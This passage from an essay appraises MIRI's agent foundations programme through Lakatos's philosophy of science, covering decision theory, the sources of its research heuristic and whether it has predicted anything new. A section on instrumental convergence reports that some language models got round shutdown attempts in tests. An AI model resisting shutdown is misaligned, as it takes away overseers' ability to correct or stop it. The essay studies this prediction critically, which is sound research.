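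He also worries about commitment races. If other agents have to adapt to whatever an agent has already committed to, each of them has a reason to commit first, before it has thought things through. *Open-minded updatelessness* proposes letting an agent that committed too early revise its starting probabilities and reconsider its plan when it becomes aware of a possibility it had never considered. The discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* raises the wider doubt that updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments, because they are stuck with poor starting assumptions and fail to coordinate with one another. Demski and a colleague have tried to build UDT on logical inductors, to cover agents that are unsure about mathematics as well as coin flips, but they ran into several of the problems Dai raised.

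Some later work avoids impossible suppositions. In 2025, Meulemans and colleagues described embedded agents that treat their own actions as evidence about similar agents, which is closer to EDT than to FDT. Two identical agents of this kind can still cooperate, without a graph of logical dependence. If this approach holds up, the programme may not have needed FDT.

### Belt or core?

Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT as a modest change. Like EDT and CDT, it maximises expected utility, and in their view it differs from CDT only in how the agent reasons about hypothetical actions, which Joyce's theorem left open. On this account, the treatment of hypothetical actions belongs to the protective belt. It is an adjustable assumption that the general rule needs to yield recommendations, just as Newton's laws needed the positions of the planets to yield predictions.

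The change may go deeper. Schwarz doubts that Joyce's theorem applies to FDT. The theorem requires that when an agent supposes an act, it is certain within that supposition that it has performed the act. But an FDT agent assesses a refusal to pay blackmail by imagining a world where nobody blackmails it and it has nothing to refuse. An updateless agent also doesn't act on its current probabilities, although revising probabilities in the light of evidence was central to the standard model. FDT and UDT therefore change what a rational agent evaluates, from an action to the output of a procedure or a whole policy.

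If expected utility applied to actions were the hard core, Yudkowsky and Soares would have left the programme when they published FDT. Nobody seems to have thought they had, and Soares and Fallenstein had made decision theory one of the founding topics. This is further evidence that the core lies elsewhere, in the belief that there is a general mathematical theory of agents and that people need it before they build powerful agents. FDT is an unusually deep revision of the protective belt. Yudkowsky and Soares follow the negative heuristic when they call their largest open problem technical, since they blame missing mathematics and not the search for a single correct rule.

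### A problem that philosophers had first

Newcomb's problem was nearly half a century old when FDT appeared, and most of the people who had worked on it had no interest in AI safety. Allan Gibbard and William Harper had set out the conflict between CDT and EDT by 1978. Yudkowsky and Soares say that David Gauthier, Wolfgang Spohn and others explored similar ideas, and one of Spohn's articles is subtitled "Why Causal Decision Theorists Should One-Box". Schwarz, who refereed a version of the FDT paper, complained that it didn't mention Gauthier or Justin Fisher's "Disposition-Based Decision Theory", which he thought closely resembled FDT. Game theorists also began the study of programs that read each other's code.

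Philosophers have also continued to debate CDT without drawing on FDT. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Schwarz discusses Arif Ahmed's argument about the principle behind taking two boxes, which is that nobody should choose an act they know to be worse than some identifiable alternative. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle for single acts also supports it for sequences of acts, where it counts against CDT. Two papers from 2021, one by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer and one by J. Dmitri Gallow, also suggest that CDT's recommendations are bad in some sequences of choices.

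Newcomb's problem therefore isn't specific to agent foundations. Lakatos grouped theories by their hard core and heuristic, and people can work on the same puzzle without sharing either. Most philosophers in this debate want to know which act is rational. Yudkowsky and Soares want one procedure that a machine could follow and wouldn't replace if it could rewrite itself. The division isn't sharp, since Schwarz also considers what an engineer should build but gives a different answer. The five-and-ten problem is more specific to the programme, because it arises for an agent that proves theorems about its own source code, and philosophers who were thinking about people had little reason to look for it.

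## Where did the programme's positive heuristic come from?

People find puzzles like the five-and-ten problem by habitually asking what happens if an agent reasons about its own program. In Lakatos's terms, this habit belongs to a programme's positive heuristic, its partly stated plan for what to work on next. Newton's plan came from his theory. He gave up his first model because it broke his own laws. Agent foundations researchers more clearly share habits of work than a hard core, so their plan may have come from something other than a theory.

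Nobody in the field seems to have set the plan out in full. But texts that its researchers wrote between 2014 and 2022 contain at least five instructions:

- Ask what you would still be unable to do if the task were much easier.
- Find a solution that works with unlimited computing power before looking for one that runs on a real machine.
- Start from an ideal agent and remove one idealization at a time.
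- Test a design by letting it reason about itself, and by supposing that something searches very hard for its weak points.
- Get the concepts clear before looking for applications.

### A computer the size of Jupiter

Soares explained the first two instructions in *MIRI's Approach*, a post for MIRI's summer fundraiser in 2015. He imagined a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to the internet and to robotic factories, whose owner wants the universe to contain as much diamond as possible. Nobody would know how to program it. By contrast, he thought people already knew in principle how to make such a computer answer questions about pictures. Suppose a box shows a picture, asks about it and scores the answers. The computer could then proceed as follows:

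1. Treat every program up to some length as a guess about how the box works.
2. Discard the guesses that don't match what the box has done so far.
3. Give the answers that the remaining guesses predict will score highest, with more weight on the shorter ones.

This is a cut-down AIXI, which only needs a score to maximise. The box has to be indestructible because the computer would otherwise probably break it open and fake the score. There is no ready-made score for diamond, so the computer would have to find carbon atoms in its own model of the world, a problem described in the founding agenda.

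Soares concluded that people could already solve some open problems in AI with absurd amounts of computing power, but could not solve others with any amount. Deep learning is a powerful tool for the first kind. MIRI looked for the second kind, because those problems show where a concept is missing. It then applied filters much like those in the founding agenda, such as whether anyone else was likely to do the work. Soares thought the controversial part was the question used to generate the problems, not the filters.

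The order of events shows the third instruction most clearly. In 2000 Hutter extended Solomonoff's 1964 predictor into an agent that acts as well as observes. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein asked how to remove the boundary between such an agent and its world, and in 2019 Demski and Garrabrant surveyed the other idealizations that would have to be dropped along with that boundary.

Several commenters on Soares's post thought that assuming unlimited computing power could mislead researchers. One argued that the puzzle about carbon atoms comes from picturing an agent like AIXI, which has enough computing power to use a single true model of everything. A machine with limited resources would switch between several models, some coarser than others, and would have to recognise carbon atoms in each. Another said that two agents with unlimited computing power run into paradoxes when they try to reason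 about each other. This objection has some force against the work on reflective oracles, which partly solves a difficulty that the second instruction created.

A third commenter compared modern machine learning to computer graphics, where there is no exact answer and people choose between approximations by trying them. Soares replied that the builders of expert systems in the 1970s, which reasoned from hand-written rules, could have said the same before Judea Pearl and others connected networks of probabilities with Bayesian inference and made a whole class of improvised methods obsolete. The commenter answered that Pearl's networks had replaced expert systems in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks were replacing most of the rest decades later. Soares's example is still a real case of a missing concept, but a less impressive one than he suggested.

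### Deconfusion

MIRI's staff came to call the search for clear concepts *deconfusion*. MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018), which several of them wrote under Soares's byline, explains it as becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". As a ten-year-old, Soares was puzzled that eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and wondered what happens if one subtracts infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were at least as confused. By twenty, Soares was no longer confused, because he had learned concepts that Georg Cantor and others had worked out since 1700.

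Soares valued logical induction because it gave a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, which nobody had been able to write down a few years earlier. He added that machine-learning researchers don't use logical induction or functional decision theory, and aren't expected to. He also thought some confusions can't be resolved until others have been, which would make the work hard to speed up by adding people.

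For readers who found this obscure, the post recommended *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, Yudkowsky's dialogue about a world that tries to land on the Moon before it has calculus or Newton's mechanics. MIRI's *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* puts the analogy as a question: at what angle and speed would a cannonball go into orbit, if the earth were a perfect sphere without an atmosphere? The answer for a cannon at ground level is to fire it horizontally at

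v = √(gR) ≈ √(9.8 m/s² × 6,370,000 m) ≈ 7.9 km/s

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and R the radius of the earth. This is useless as gunnery. But somebody who can't work it out doesn't understand orbits, and will not get a rocket to the Moon by pointing it there. In a longer version from the Future of Life Institute, a civilisation reaches space by trial and error and only then discovers that it can't steer to a particular place.

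The analogy benefits from hindsight, as MIRI concedes, because everyone now knows that gravitation and calculus were the right things to study. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* adds that Newtonian mechanics would have been useful for a flight to the Moon but not sufficient, because many other problems were at least as hard. Soares's other precedents have a similar weakness. He cites Alan Turing and Alonzo Church on computation, Andrey Kolmogorov on probability and Shannon on chess, all of whom succeeded, so the list doesn't show how often this kind of work fails.

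Turing's definition of computability shows what success in agent foundations might look like. In a dialogue between Alex Altair and Elizabeth, a fellow writer on LessWrong, Altair recalls that mathematicians once agreed that there were calculations a person could actually carry out, but not on how to define them. Turing's definition persuaded them, and within a few years they had proved that every rival definition was either equivalent to his or narrower. Altair expects a paradigm for agent foundations to arrive in the same way, when somebody publishes a framework and other researchers recognise that it is right. Elizabeth asks whether reducing confusion is useful if it doesn't lead to predictions. Altair thinks it is, because better ideas make research faster, but he admits that people can feel less confused even when their beliefs make no sense. Mathematicians had more than that feeling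 as evidence for Turing's definition, because the rival definitions converged, which infra-Bayesian agents, logical inductors and coalitions of subagents have not done.

The heuristic probably came from older fields that the researchers had studied, and from an older worry. It can't have come from the rocket story, because Yudkowsky and his colleagues used that story to explain work they were already doing.

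### Theoretical computer science

Of the possible sources, computer science is the best documented. Solomonoff's and Hutter's work predated the programme, and its researchers acknowledged their debt to it. In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter defined a universal measure of intelligence, which scores an agent by how much reward it can earn across all computable environments. Soares and Fallenstein said in a footnote that this was the type of formalization they were looking for, although it made too many simplifying assumptions. In 2015 Soares credited Legg and Hutter with the brute-force method of the three steps above. He also described MIRI's question about easier tasks as a version of reduction, the standard practice in computability theory of turning one problem into another that is better understood.

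This origin accounts for the first three instructions and for the work on world-models and the agent's place inside them, but not for the concern with safety. According to Soares, the founders of Google DeepMind named the completion of Legg's thesis as one of four signs that the time was right to start building general AI. MIRI instead took the gaps in the same theory as a reason to do more theoretical work.

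### Economics and Bayesian decision theory

Economics and statistics supplied the first model of the agent. Von Neumann and Morgenstern published in the 1940s, and the founding agenda begins by representing preferences as a utility function. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair lists Bayesian probability first among his tools and describes von Neumann and Morgenstern's model of rationality as a core framing. Their influence is therefore as clear as Hutter's. It explains why researchers keep asking what an ideal agent would believe and prefer, and why corrigibility appeared as a problem about combining two utility functions. But their theory gives no reason to start by assuming unlimited computing power.

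Economists' use of such theories is a closer match. In general equilibrium theory, the question is whether any set of prices can make supply equal demand in every market at once. Kenneth Arrow, Gerard Debreu and Lionel McKenzie proved in the 1950s that one can, for idealized consumers and firms. Nobody has ever seen the economy they described. In *Appraising General Equilibrium Analysis* (1985), E. Roy Weintraub asked what kind of theory this is, and reconstructed it as part of a Lakatosian research programme.

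In Weintraub's reconstruction, the Arrow–Debreu–McKenzie model is an instance of the programme's hard core. The long effort to prove that an equilibrium exists was a "hardening" of that core, in which economists learned exactly what they were assuming. The core guides applied work in the protective belts, which critics can assess for theoretical and empirical progress. The positive heuristic connects the formal theory to the empirical studies.

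Agent foundations has existence proofs too. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that there is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit, and Fallenstein and colleagues proved that an oracle can answer questions about programs that consult it. Each result shows that an ideal is consistent, much as the economists' proofs did. But neither result hardened the core of agent foundations, because a researcher can reject either construction and stay in the programme. The economists also had applied belts with data about actual markets, and agent foundations has had little that is comparable.

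Salanti (1991) objected to Weintraub's reconstruction even with those belts. In *Roy Weintraub's Studies in Appraisal*, he argued that general equilibrium theories clearly lack the additional empirical content that Lakatos demanded, and he asked in his subtitle whether Weintraub was offering "Lakatosian consolations". A defender of agent foundations who appeals to this precedent faces a stronger form of this objection.

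There is also little sign that the economists' practice influenced MIRI's. Soares's list of precedents includes logicians, mathematicians and engineers but no economists. The two programmes may be alike only because people who study ideal agents run into similar difficulties.

### Mathematical logic

The habit of testing designs by self-reference comes from mathematical logic. Gödel's theorems date from 1931 and Löb's from 1955, decades before MIRI researchers used them to ask whether an agent can trust its successor. The Löbian obstacle, FairBot and the proof that makes itself true in the five-and-ten problem all depend on these theorems.

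The researchers' backgrounds fit this account. MIRI wrote in a 2018 post that many of its staff came from physics, and that those from programming tended to be interested in type theory, formal logic or probability. MIRI also recommended Garrabrant's exercises on fixed points to people who wanted to develop intuitions for its problems. But fixed points matter in both economics and logic, and agent foundations uses both kinds, so the exercises support the two origins about equally.

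The reason for wanting an agent to approve a successor had to come from outside logic. Löb's theorem had been available for half a century, and logicians had felt no need to apply it to machines that redesign themselves.

### A machine that improves itself

The question arose from an old idea about AI, that a machine could improve itself. Soares and Fallenstein trace this idea to the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, and to I. J. Good's remark in 1965 that such a machine might set off an "intelligence explosion". If a machine is going to rewrite its own code, its makers need to know that the rewritten version will have the same goals as the original.

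Yudkowsky was discussing these prospects well before MIRI had a technical agenda. The 2018 post describes conversations about them in 1998 in which Yudkowsky and Anna Salamon, later a member of MIRI's board, said things that now sound confused. The post's list of MIRI's contributions to conceptual progress includes, near the top, the "Gandhi argument" for stable goals. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people killed and can foresee what he would do after taking it. Similarly, an agent that judges changes to itself by its present goals will by default keep those goals.

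This origin explains several choices that the other fields don't. Researchers wanted agents that can trust more capable versions of themselves. Soares and colleagues required a corrigible agent to build corrigible successors. Yudkowsky and Soares criticised causal decision theory because an agent using it would rewrite itself to use something else, a problem few philosophers had thought important. The origin also explains why the agenda favours problems that people can't safely hand over to an AI, since a machine that improves itself will do much of the later research.

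Fear of self-improvement explains less about the programme's method, because someone with that fear could study small programs that modify themselves, or lobby for a ban. The evidence is also largely retrospective. MIRI described the 1998 conversations twenty years later and had reason to present them as the start of a steady advance.

### Computer security

People who work in computer security assume that an intelligent opponent is looking for the one flaw they missed. John Wentworth applies this assumption to AI in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022). He starts from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people optimize for it. In a story he retells, planners reward a Soviet factory for the number of nails it makes and get tiny, useless ones. They then reward it for total weight and get lumps of steel.

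Wentworth thinks researchers can avoid this fate if they find what he calls the "True Name" of a concept, a mathematical definition that still works under heavy optimization. His example is a secure device that leaks radio signals. The designers make sure that the leak has zero correlation with the signals inside, but an opponent extracts information with subtler statistics. A small case shows how this can happen. Let the internal signal X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the leak Y be X². The correlation is zero, because Y shows no overall tendency to rise or fall as X rises. Yet anyone who sees Y = 0 knows that X is 0. The designers should have used *mutual information*, which counts everything that Y reveals about X:

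I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) · log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ]

For this device it comes to about 0.92 bits, out of 1.58 bits in the signal. If the designers reduce it to zero, no opponent, however clever, can learn anything from the leak. Wentworth wants definitions of goals, optimization and human values that are as reliable as this one. He grants that people sometimes find a secure method first and prove it secure later, as happened with one-time pads in cryptography, but without the proof they may not know which parts they can safely change.

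Security describes the second half of the fourth instruction better than any other field does, but there is little evidence that the instruction came from security. Wentworth wrote eight years after the agenda. MIRI's 2018 post mentions a "security mindset" that MIRI tries to encourage, but only to explain why MIRI would keep its research private, not how it chooses problems. The 2014 agenda already had an example of a search that exploits what its designers overlooked, but that example, the circuit that turned itself into a radio, came from research on evolving hardware. Goodhart's law is named after an economist. MIRI may have had the security habit from early on, but in the documents it appears mainly as a later way of explaining the work.

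### Which origin explains which problem

| Problem | Likeliest source | What the source leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling a world that contains the agent | Universal induction | Why to solve it before building such agents |
| Probabilities for unproved mathematics | Bayesian probability and logic | Why it matters for safety |
| Choosing when others can predict the choice | Newcomb's problem and other work in philosophy | The demand for a rule that an agent would keep after rewriting itself |
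| Trusting a successor | The idea of self-improving AI, with Löb's theorem | Why the first models act only on proofs |
| Accepting correction | Worry about risk | The use of utility functions to state the problem |
| Goals that survive hard optimization | Economics or security | Why a mathematical definition should exist |

Most of the problems arose from both a formal tool in one of the older fields and the concern with powerful machines, which gave researchers a reason to apply the tool to something its inventors had ignored.

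### Did the hard core produce the plan?

If worry about AI were enough to produce the heuristic, people with the same worry should have ended up with the same plan. Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, showed why they didn't. MIRI's *February 2017 newsletter* (2017) announced her account of the motives behind the work on highly reliable agents, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The first AI systems able to change the course of history will be good at planning, in the sense of foreseeing the consequences of actions and choosing between them.
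2. By default, the planning will go on inside a component that training has produced and nobody understands.
3. Planning of that kind will probably serve some goal that nobody chose.
4. The default result is therefore a catastrophe.

Taylor saw four ways to respond. Developers could use limited systems as tools and leave the planning to people. They could hope that the parts they understand stay in control. They could try to align a system whose planning is hidden, as Paul Christiano was doing. Or theorists could look for a simple core of good reasoning for developers to build on. Only the search for a simple core leads to agent foundations, and Taylor added that nobody had yet argued cleanly that decision theory and MIRI's other topics were the right way to conduct it. The choice rested mostly on intuitions that were hard to defend explicitly.

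People also used the method without worrying about disaster. Shannon wasn't trying to prevent one when he described perfect chess. MIRI's approach to brute force came from Legg and Hutter's general theory of intelligence, which others took as a reason to start building.

The hard core might still connect the two, but it supports only the fifth instruction. If agency has a general theory, and people need it before they can safely build powerful agents, then they should get their concepts clear first. That instruction adds little to the core, and the other four don't follow from the core. Wentworth suggests looking for a general theory in a different way, by comparing many instances of a concept and abstracting out what they share. Altair keeps a list of examples that runs from a ball rolling down a hill to biological evolution. Researchers who start from such examples can accept the whole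 core without ever describing an ideal agent with unlimited computing power.

Part of the heuristic came from the researchers' training and taste. Soares wrote in 2015 that MIRI had selected its three researchers for their ability in mathematics and computer science. By 2018 MIRI was relaxing a rule that new staff had to fit its research taste extremely closely, because its newer research seemed to "give out its own guideposts" more than the agent foundations agenda did. A positive heuristic is supposed to provide such guideposts, so this is evidence against crediting that agenda with a strong one. It also suggests that much of the plan was never written down, and that MIRI passed it on by hiring people who already shared it.

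Training can't fully explain the heuristic either. Altair says that theory is his comparative advantage and that functional decision theory never much interested him, both of which sound like temperament. But in his case the problems determined what he learned. He knew virtually nothing about dynamical systems, the mathematics of how states change over time, until his questions about optimization kept leading him there.

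The dates suggest that the method came first. Shannon, Solomonoff and Hutter had worked it out by 2000 for their own purposes. People worried about self-improving machines then adopted it and chose the problems that bore on their worry. Soares says that MIRI had found problems for its 2014 agenda by asking what would stay unsolved if the task were easier, and in 2015 he devoted most of a long post to justifying that question. On this reading, the belief that safety depends on a general theory of agents is partly a defence of how the researchers already worked. The programme therefore differs from Lakatos's account of Newton, in which the core generates the problems, because its problems came mostly from older fields and its core explains why someone concerned about AI should care about them.

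Lakatos allowed a programme to change its heuristic and keep its core, and MIRI tried to do this in 2018. It began to write software, much of it in Haskell, to test its researchers' intuitions, and it looked for new foundations for optimization that would be easier to understand than those of deep learning. The aim was still deconfusion. MIRI also decided to keep most of its results private, so outsiders had little evidence for judging whether the new plan was better than the old one.

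## Has the programme predicted or explained anything new?

Lakatos judged a programme's plan mainly by whether it led to the discovery of novel facts. Agent foundations mostly produces theorems, so there are few candidates. Whether any of them qualifies depends partly on what "novel" means, which philosophers have debated since the 1970s.

### What makes a fact novel

At first Lakatos mainly counted a fact as novel if nobody knew it already and no rival programme predicted it. The return of Halley's comet meets this standard, but the shift in Mercury's orbit does not, because astronomers had known about it for decades when Einstein explained it. By this rule the explanation gave Einstein's programme no advantage over Newton's, although people generally thought it counted in Einstein's favour.

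Elie Zahar proposed an amendment, which Lakatos accepted in their joint paper, published in 1976 after Lakatos's death. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the amendment counts a fact as novel for a programme if no rival predicts it and either it was previously unknown or the programme's hard core was not devised to explain it. Mercury's orbit now counts as novel because Einstein had been working on other problems. According to *On Novel Facts*, Zahar had complained in 1973 that Lakatos wavered between demanding strict predictions and giving some credit for new explanations of known results.

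John Worrall and others defend a related view called *use-novelty*. *Novel Evidence and Severe Tests* states the rule that evidence tests a hypothesis only if nobody used that evidence to construct the hypothesis. Suppose a creationist says that God made the rocks with exactly the fossils that geologists have found. This fits the fossil record perfectly, but only because the creationist looked at the record first. If geologists had found different fossils, the creationist could have fitted the hypothesis to those in the same way.

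The view that successful predictions support a theory more than facts it was built to fit is called *predictivism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018). *Novel Evidence and Severe Tests* offers a deeper reason for caring about novelty, which is that severe tests matter. Roughly, a test is severe if a false hypothesis would probably fail it:

severity = 1 − P(the hypothesis passes, given that it is false)

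Suppose we test whether a pupil has learned something by asking ten true-or-false questions. A pupil who guesses gets at least five right 62% of the time but at least nine right only about 1% of the time, so requiring five right answers is a weak test and requiring nine is a severe one.

### Would most goals favour staying on?

The best-known prediction associated with the programme is *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different goals will mostly seek the same means, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. A counting argument makes "mostly" precise. Soares and colleagues relied on instrumental convergence when they asked how to build a shutdown button.

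Suppose a machine can end up in any of five states. In one of them it is off, and it can reach the other four only by staying on. Give each state a value at random, in the same way for all five and without ties. Each state is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the machine does best by staying on is

4 / (4 + 1) = 80%

With n states to reach instead of four, the chance is n / (n + 1). Resources work much the same way. If the machine can reach six states by earning some money and two others by not earning it, the best of the eight is among the six for three quarters of possible goals. The machine doesn't have to value survival or money for its own sake.

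This argument assumes only that the machine can rank the outcomes, identify which ones it can reach and pick the best. It doesn't need expected utility, because nothing in the example is uncertain, and it doesn't use logical induction, reflective oracles or functional decision theory. Omohundro predicted in 2007, seven years before the founding agenda, that self-improving systems would protect their goals from change. If machines do behave this way, most of the credit should therefore go to an idea that the programme started with. A protective belt makes a programme progressive only if it adds predictions, and this prediction could be made without the belt.

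The count also depends on how one describes the states. If the machine can be off in any of four rooms, and these count as four states, only half of its possible goals favour staying on. Supporters can plausibly reply that a running machine has far more to do than a stopped one, so a finer description will add more running states than stopped ones. But they also need a reason to think that training picks goals roughly in proportion to how many there are, because developers who reward a machine for stopping on request are not choosing its goals at random. Thorstad made this kind of objection to Krakovna and Kramar's theorem.

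The machine in the example always has a favourite state. Thornley identifies this assumption, called completeness, as one that designers could drop. The argument does not apply to an agent with no preference between a longer and a shorter life. This work in the belt suggests a conditional prediction: agents trained to have such gaps in their preferences will not give up anything to avoid shutdown, even in situations unlike their training, while similar agents trained in the ordinary way sometimes will.

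There seems to be little reason to expect this without the theory, so it could meet even Lakatos's original definition of a novel fact. Cullen and colleagues have made a start with agents that collect coins on small grids. But the training was meant to produce the gaps, so finding them is a weak test. A stronger test would be how agents behave in unfamiliar settings where they have something to lose.

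### What can current models confirm?

In tests, some recent language models have got round attempts to shut them down, although clear instructions have reduced or removed this behaviour in several of them. The forecast of this behaviour was made before such models existed and without using these results, so it is both temporally novel and use-novel.

Shutdown resistance in language models is not a very severe test of the programme's prediction. The models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off, and developers reward them for finishing tasks. Either could make a model resist shutdown without reasoning about how being off would affect its goals.

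Suppose the forecast is false, but each of thirteen models has a 20% chance of resisting for some other reason. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one model resists is

1 − 0.8¹³ ≈ 95%

The forecast that some model will resist would then pass 19 times out of 20 even though it is false. The forecast that the three most capable models will all resist is far more demanding, because it would pass by luck only 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. But someone must make it beforehand, and it doesn't rule out rival explanations that predict the same pattern, such as the most capable models having had the most training in finishing tasks.

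A commenter on Altair's post *Agent foundations* claims a success that is closer to the programme's mathematics. Solomonoff's predictor favours the shorter programs among those that fit the data so far. The commenter predicted that language models would be reasonably good at this kind of prediction from the prompt alone, without further training, and reports that they apparently are. Conversely, the commenter adds, Peter Bloem found that pretraining a model on a similar task improved its prediction of ordinary text. Solomonoff published his theory in the 1960s, so he didn't construct it to fit language models. But "reasonably good" is a weak prediction, and anyone who thinks that large models are good at finding patterns might have expected the same. The commenter describes the connection as very loose and would like to see a follow-up experiment.

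Even a clear success would be odd for agent foundations to claim. It would support Solomonoff's theory, which the programme started from and meant to improve on with its work on embedded agents. Lakatos asked each new theory in a series to predict something the previous one did not.

The programme's later theories do differ in what they imply about choices. Some of the differences would show up in simple questions.

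| Theory of choice | What an agent that follows it does |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | Has no cyclic preferences; a small bonus always breaks a tie |
| Thornley's incomplete preferences | Has some ties that a small bonus doesn't break |
| Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism | May prefer a coin toss between two bets to either bet when it doesn't know the odds |
| Garrabrant's geometric rationality | May prefer a coin toss between two people's interests to favouring either |

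Random choices between each pair of three options, with no ties, produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. If systems become more coherent as they become more capable, their rate of cycles should fall well below a quarter. That result would support the bridging claim about how machines develop, but it would not help anyone choose between the theories in the table.

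The remaining rows could help, but Kosoy, Thornley and Garrabrant mainly study how an agent could or should choose. If a language model had no preference for coin tosses, that would not refute infra-Bayesianism, because it isn't a theory of what language models do. The protective belt therefore has testable content, but the researchers who developed it have not made their theories depend on the results.

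### Do theorists need experiments?

Altair thinks the request for experiments misunderstands the work. Being asked which ones he plans to run feels to him like being asked why he hasn't soldered a prototype. In ordinary science, as he sees it, people observe a phenomenon and look for the laws behind it. With AI, he thinks they already know the laws, which are the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms, and must work out which phenomena will follow, such as what proportion of systems will show instrumental convergence. He believes the answers already follow from what people know, as the truth of a conjecture follows from the axioms.

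Observing a fact can be useful even when it follows from what somebody already knows. Someone who had the plans for Soares and Fallenstein's Rube Goldberg machine, for example, would still be sensible to drop a ball in and watch. A logical inductor similarly learns about long calculations partly from the results of shorter ones.

Altair doesn't claim that pure thought is enough. He says he has needed decades of living among agents, and he doubts that even Archimedes could have worked out the theory of computation without experience of suitable machines. But he thinks people in Charles Babbage's time could have done it without first inventing transistors, if they had tried. He also points out that cosmologists have built a precise theory of the universe's origin without being able to intervene in it, and that nuclear physicists got their first detonations mostly right.

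These examples support him only in part. Cosmologists can't rerun the Big Bang, but they observe its effects and use them to reject theories. In the discussion under *Agent foundations*, a critic objects that successful theories usually began with mistakes and improved because people checked them against experiments. A theorist who can't think of a relevant experiment can't discover that a framework is wrong for the problem. The critic adds that most pure mathematics never finds a practical use, and that people think otherwise because they mostly hear about the exceptions. Studying something that doesn't exist yet isn't unusual either, since scientists run experiments in search of a room-temperature superconductor.

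Altair replied that the critic had wrongly taken him to reject all contact with reality. He said he worried constantly about whether his assumptions matched the world, and would look for ways to apply a theory once he had one that made strong claims. "But I don't even have one yet, so there's not really anything to check," he wrote. He had been working for a little over three years and thought he might need a few more. He also said he wanted a theory that could make testable predictions about current and near-future systems.

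This narrows the dispute, because both sides now accept that the theory must eventually be tested. They still disagree about whether observations would help to find the theory. Another commenter mentions Kleiber's law, which says that an animal's energy use rises roughly with the ¾ power of its mass. An animal 10,000 times as heavy as another uses only about 1,000 times as much energy. The law gave theorists a definite pattern to explain, and Geoffrey West and colleagues later explained it by the networks that carry resources around the body. Agency may be more like metabolism than like computation, in which case observing agents would be a good way to find the regularities that a theory should explain.

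In June 2026 the pseudonymous writer Fernand0 rejected that compromise in a series of posts, *Toward a paradigm for agent foundations*. Fernand0 argues that agent foundations doesn't need "empirical grounding", whether or not its subject is well defined. If it is, future textbooks will include a self-contained theory of agency, just as they include a theory of computation. Building computers put the theory of computation to use but didn't make it any truer. If the subject is ill-defined, researchers should study whatever remains once the confusion has gone.

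Fernand0 illustrates the bad case with someone in the early 1800s who wants one explanation for the blue of lapis lazuli, the blue of the sky and the use of blue as a symbol of death in German Romantic poetry. Each has its own explanation, and a person who understood them all would stop looking for a shared one. Theorists can also do much more with some abstractions than with others. For example, there is far more to say about numbers in general than about houses in general.

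The argument is right about a finished theory, but researchers don't have one yet. They have to decide now whether agency is like numbers, which can be studied apart from particular things, or like blueness, which has different causes in different things. People learned this about blueness by studying stones and skies. A proof can't settle the question for agency, because it shows only what follows from a definition, not whether the definition fits anything.

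Even in the theory of computation, a correct result may matter little in practice. Suppose one algorithm takes 10³⁰ × n² steps on a problem of size n, and another takes 2ⁿ. Theorists class the first as efficient and the second as inefficient, but at n = 100 the second is about 8,000 times as fast.

### What a funder made of it

In 2017 Daniel Dewey led work on technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had given MIRI a grant. He assessed the value of the part of MIRI's research then known as highly reliable agent design, which covered world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty and reasoning about more capable agents.

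Dewey agreed with MIRI that AIXI and causal decision theory were unsatisfactory in most of the ways it claimed, and that a mistake in the design of an advanced system could be catastrophic. But he thought that if agent foundations research reached maturity and people did little other alignment work, it would have only about a 20% chance of significantly helping anyone build aligned systems. Allowing for other research that might succeed instead, he lowered the figure to about 10%.

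One of his reasons is close to the demand for novel facts. He had found no case of anyone using a complete set of axioms for an AI system to predict, explain or fix a problem in that system. He would have accepted an explanation of a known failure, so Zahar's version of novelty would have satisfied him. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but he considered this much weaker support.

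Dewey also relied on expert opinion. Seven computer science professors, a graduate student and Open Philanthropy's technical advisers had reviewed five of MIRI's papers. Some found the work novel and impressive, but the foundation took the reviews to suggest that the work had little potential to reduce risk compared with other technical research. Dewey recognised that good work could be unpopular. He was fairly sure that MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, though few professional philosophers had taken it up. He put this down to social dynamics and poor communication, but didn't think these could explain the AI researchers' reaction, because the reviewers seemed to have understood the papers.

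His preferred alternative, based largely on Paul Christiano's ideas, was to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Much of his remaining hope for MIRI's approach came from the possibility that advanced AI wouldn't resemble the machine learning of 2017. Nine years later, the leading systems are still trained neural networks, which counts against that possibility.

Dewey's figures are judgements, and he expected some of them to be wrong. Colleagues, advisers and MIRI staff who commented on a draft disagreed with parts of it and sometimes with one another. He also said he would have been less favourable if thoughtful people at MIRI and elsewhere hadn't rated the work much more highly than he did. Still, his question was useful, and one good example of a theorem that explained a failure in a working system would have partly answered it.

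### Could it pass as mathematics?

One defence is that nobody should expect mathematics to predict facts. Lakatos wrote about mathematics before he wrote about research programmes. His *Proofs and Refutations*, which first appeared in 1963–64, is an imaginary dialogue in which a teacher and some students discuss a conjecture about solids with flat faces. If V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces, then

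V − E + F = 2

For a cube, the number of corners minus edges plus faces is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher presents a proof that the result is 2 for every polyhedron, and a student answers with a cube that has a cube-shaped hollow inside it. This solid has twice as many corners, edges and faces, so the result is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Another student wants to discard the conjecture, but the teacher would rather find out what the proof had assumed.

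As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the best response depends on what the counterexample contradicts:

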